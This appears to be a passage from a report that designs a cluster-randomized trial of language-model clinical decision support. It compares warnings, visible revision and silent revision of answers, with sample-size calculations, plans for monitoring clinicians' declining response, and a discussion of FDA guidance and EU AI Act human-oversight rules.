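Comparing the two revision groups would show what clinicians gain from seeing the change. Both the warning group and the visible-revision group learn about the hazard, so comparing them would show whether giving clinicians a remedy as well helps.

The researchers should assign clinicians, not individual cases, to the groups, as in the Kenyan trial. Otherwise each doctor would get warnings on only a quarter of her cases and might never tire of them. Some patients will still see clinicians from different groups; Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 who had seen clinical officers from both.

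In every group, the software can run the checker and the reviser on each answer and log any output it doesn't show the clinician. Researchers could then compare how clinicians in different groups handled similar flagged drafts. The extra computing should cost little, since use of the language model in the Kenyan trial averaged $0.04 per patient.

Each clinician should know which design she is using. Those in the silent-revision group would know that software may have changed some answers, but not which ones. A hospital would presumably have to tell its staff the same thing in normal use, so the trial would measure a realistic level of trust. Patients in all four groups also need protection, for example a pharmacist's review after the software records the doctor's decision and before anyone dispenses the drug.

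### How many cases the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In the worked model, at a hazard rate of 8%, clinicians accept hazards in 3.36% of answers with warnings and 1.896% with silent revision, so the test requires about 1,870 cases per group.

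This calculation assumes that every case is independent, but decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. The intracluster correlation measures how alike one clinician's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different clinicians) to 1 (identical). With 50 cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the researchers must multiply the number of cases by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 6,450 cases from 130 clinicians, and four groups need about 26,000 cases from 520 clinicians. Taking 100 cases from each clinician would reduce the number of clinicians per group only from 130 to 112. If the researchers planned three main comparisons and tightened the significance level to allow for them, each group would need to be about a third larger.

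At a hazard rate of 1%, the difference is smaller and favors warning. Detecting it would take about 7,900 independent cases per group, or 27,000 with the same clustering.

A doctor who asks 20 questions a day would supply her 50 cases in three days, too soon for alert fatigue to develop. The trial should therefore run for months and draw each doctor's 50 cases from its beginning, middle and end.

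Judging the cases would probably be the most expensive part, because reviewers would have more than four times as many to judge as physicians rated in the earlier Penda study. Reviewers could instead judge every answer the checker flagged and one in five of the rest, about 8,600 in all, and the sampled cases could be given more weight in the analysis. The estimates would then be somewhat less precise, mainly for hazards that the checker misses.

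A trial of patient outcomes would have to be far larger, as the estimate of about 139,000 patients for the Kenyan trial suggests. Most accepted hazards do no lasting harm, and treatment also fails for other reasons. Suppose that treatment fails in 2% of patients with warnings, and that one accepted hazard in ten causes a failure. Silent revision, with 14.6 fewer accepted hazards per 1,000 answers, would then prevent about 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting that difference would take about 140,000 patients per group, even without clustering. If only one accepted hazard in 50 caused a failure, it would take about 3.6 million per group. A trial of 26,000 cases could show which design leads to safer decisions, but researchers would have to infer the effect on patients.

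### Watching for a declining response

Clinicians may respond well during a trial and less well a year later. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring override rates, the ways clinicians bypass a safeguard, and how burdensome they find it. Mayo Clinic examines adoption of its tools at 90 days, according to TechTarget. But clinicians' response to the alerts about recruiting trial patients fell over 36 weeks, and if the decline was steady, a check at 90 days would have caught only about a third of it.

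Small hospitals may be unable to detect a decline quickly. To detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the response rate to correct warnings, with the same power and significance level, a hospital needs about 385 correct warnings in each period. In the worked model, that requires about 5,300 answers per period at a hazard rate of 8%, and about 43,000 at 1%. Reviewers would also have to sort the correct warnings from the false ones.

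When a system revises advice silently, doctors see no warning, so the hospital has no response to monitor. Doctors may still become less careful readers, and the hospital could test for this by occasionally having them review advice with planted errors, outside patient care.

British regulators may come to expect this kind of follow-up. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the UK government has accepted recommendations to authorize healthcare AI in stages and monitor it more closely after approval.

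### What regulators ask

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dated January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets this condition. It says the software should give relevant information about the patient, point out unknowns such as missing data, and put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the reader. The guidance is not binding. Software that doesn't meet the condition can still be legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

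Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA's 2022 guidance placed this limit under a different condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

For the woman on warfarin, a warning that names the drug and the interaction gives her doctor something specific to review. But a warning design could still fall short if it buried this message under a dozen trivial ones. A silently revised answer might meet the condition, which applies to the recommendation the doctor sees, not to earlier drafts. The new text could explain that nitrofurantoin is the better choice because the patient takes warfarin, though a fuller explanation would make the revision less silent.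 If the reviser only changed the drug's name, the doctor would lack a fact she needs to judge the advice.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Most AI decision support counts as high-risk because device law requires an outside body to assess it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

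These rules apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. They may change before then. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes the procedure. In December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI. It also wanted hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

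Silent revision fits Article 14 poorly because a doctor can disregard a revised answer but can't reverse a revision she doesn't know about. Whether this breaks the rule may depend on whether the system's output is only the final text, which she can override like any other advice, or also includes the decision to revise, which she can't. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be the doctor who uses the system, so a hospital might assign the oversight to a pharmacist who reads a log of revisions. But a pharmacist who read the log the next day would be too late to reverse a revision the doctor had already acted on. Visible revision with a button to restore the original text would avoid this problem, though the doctor would have a little more to read.
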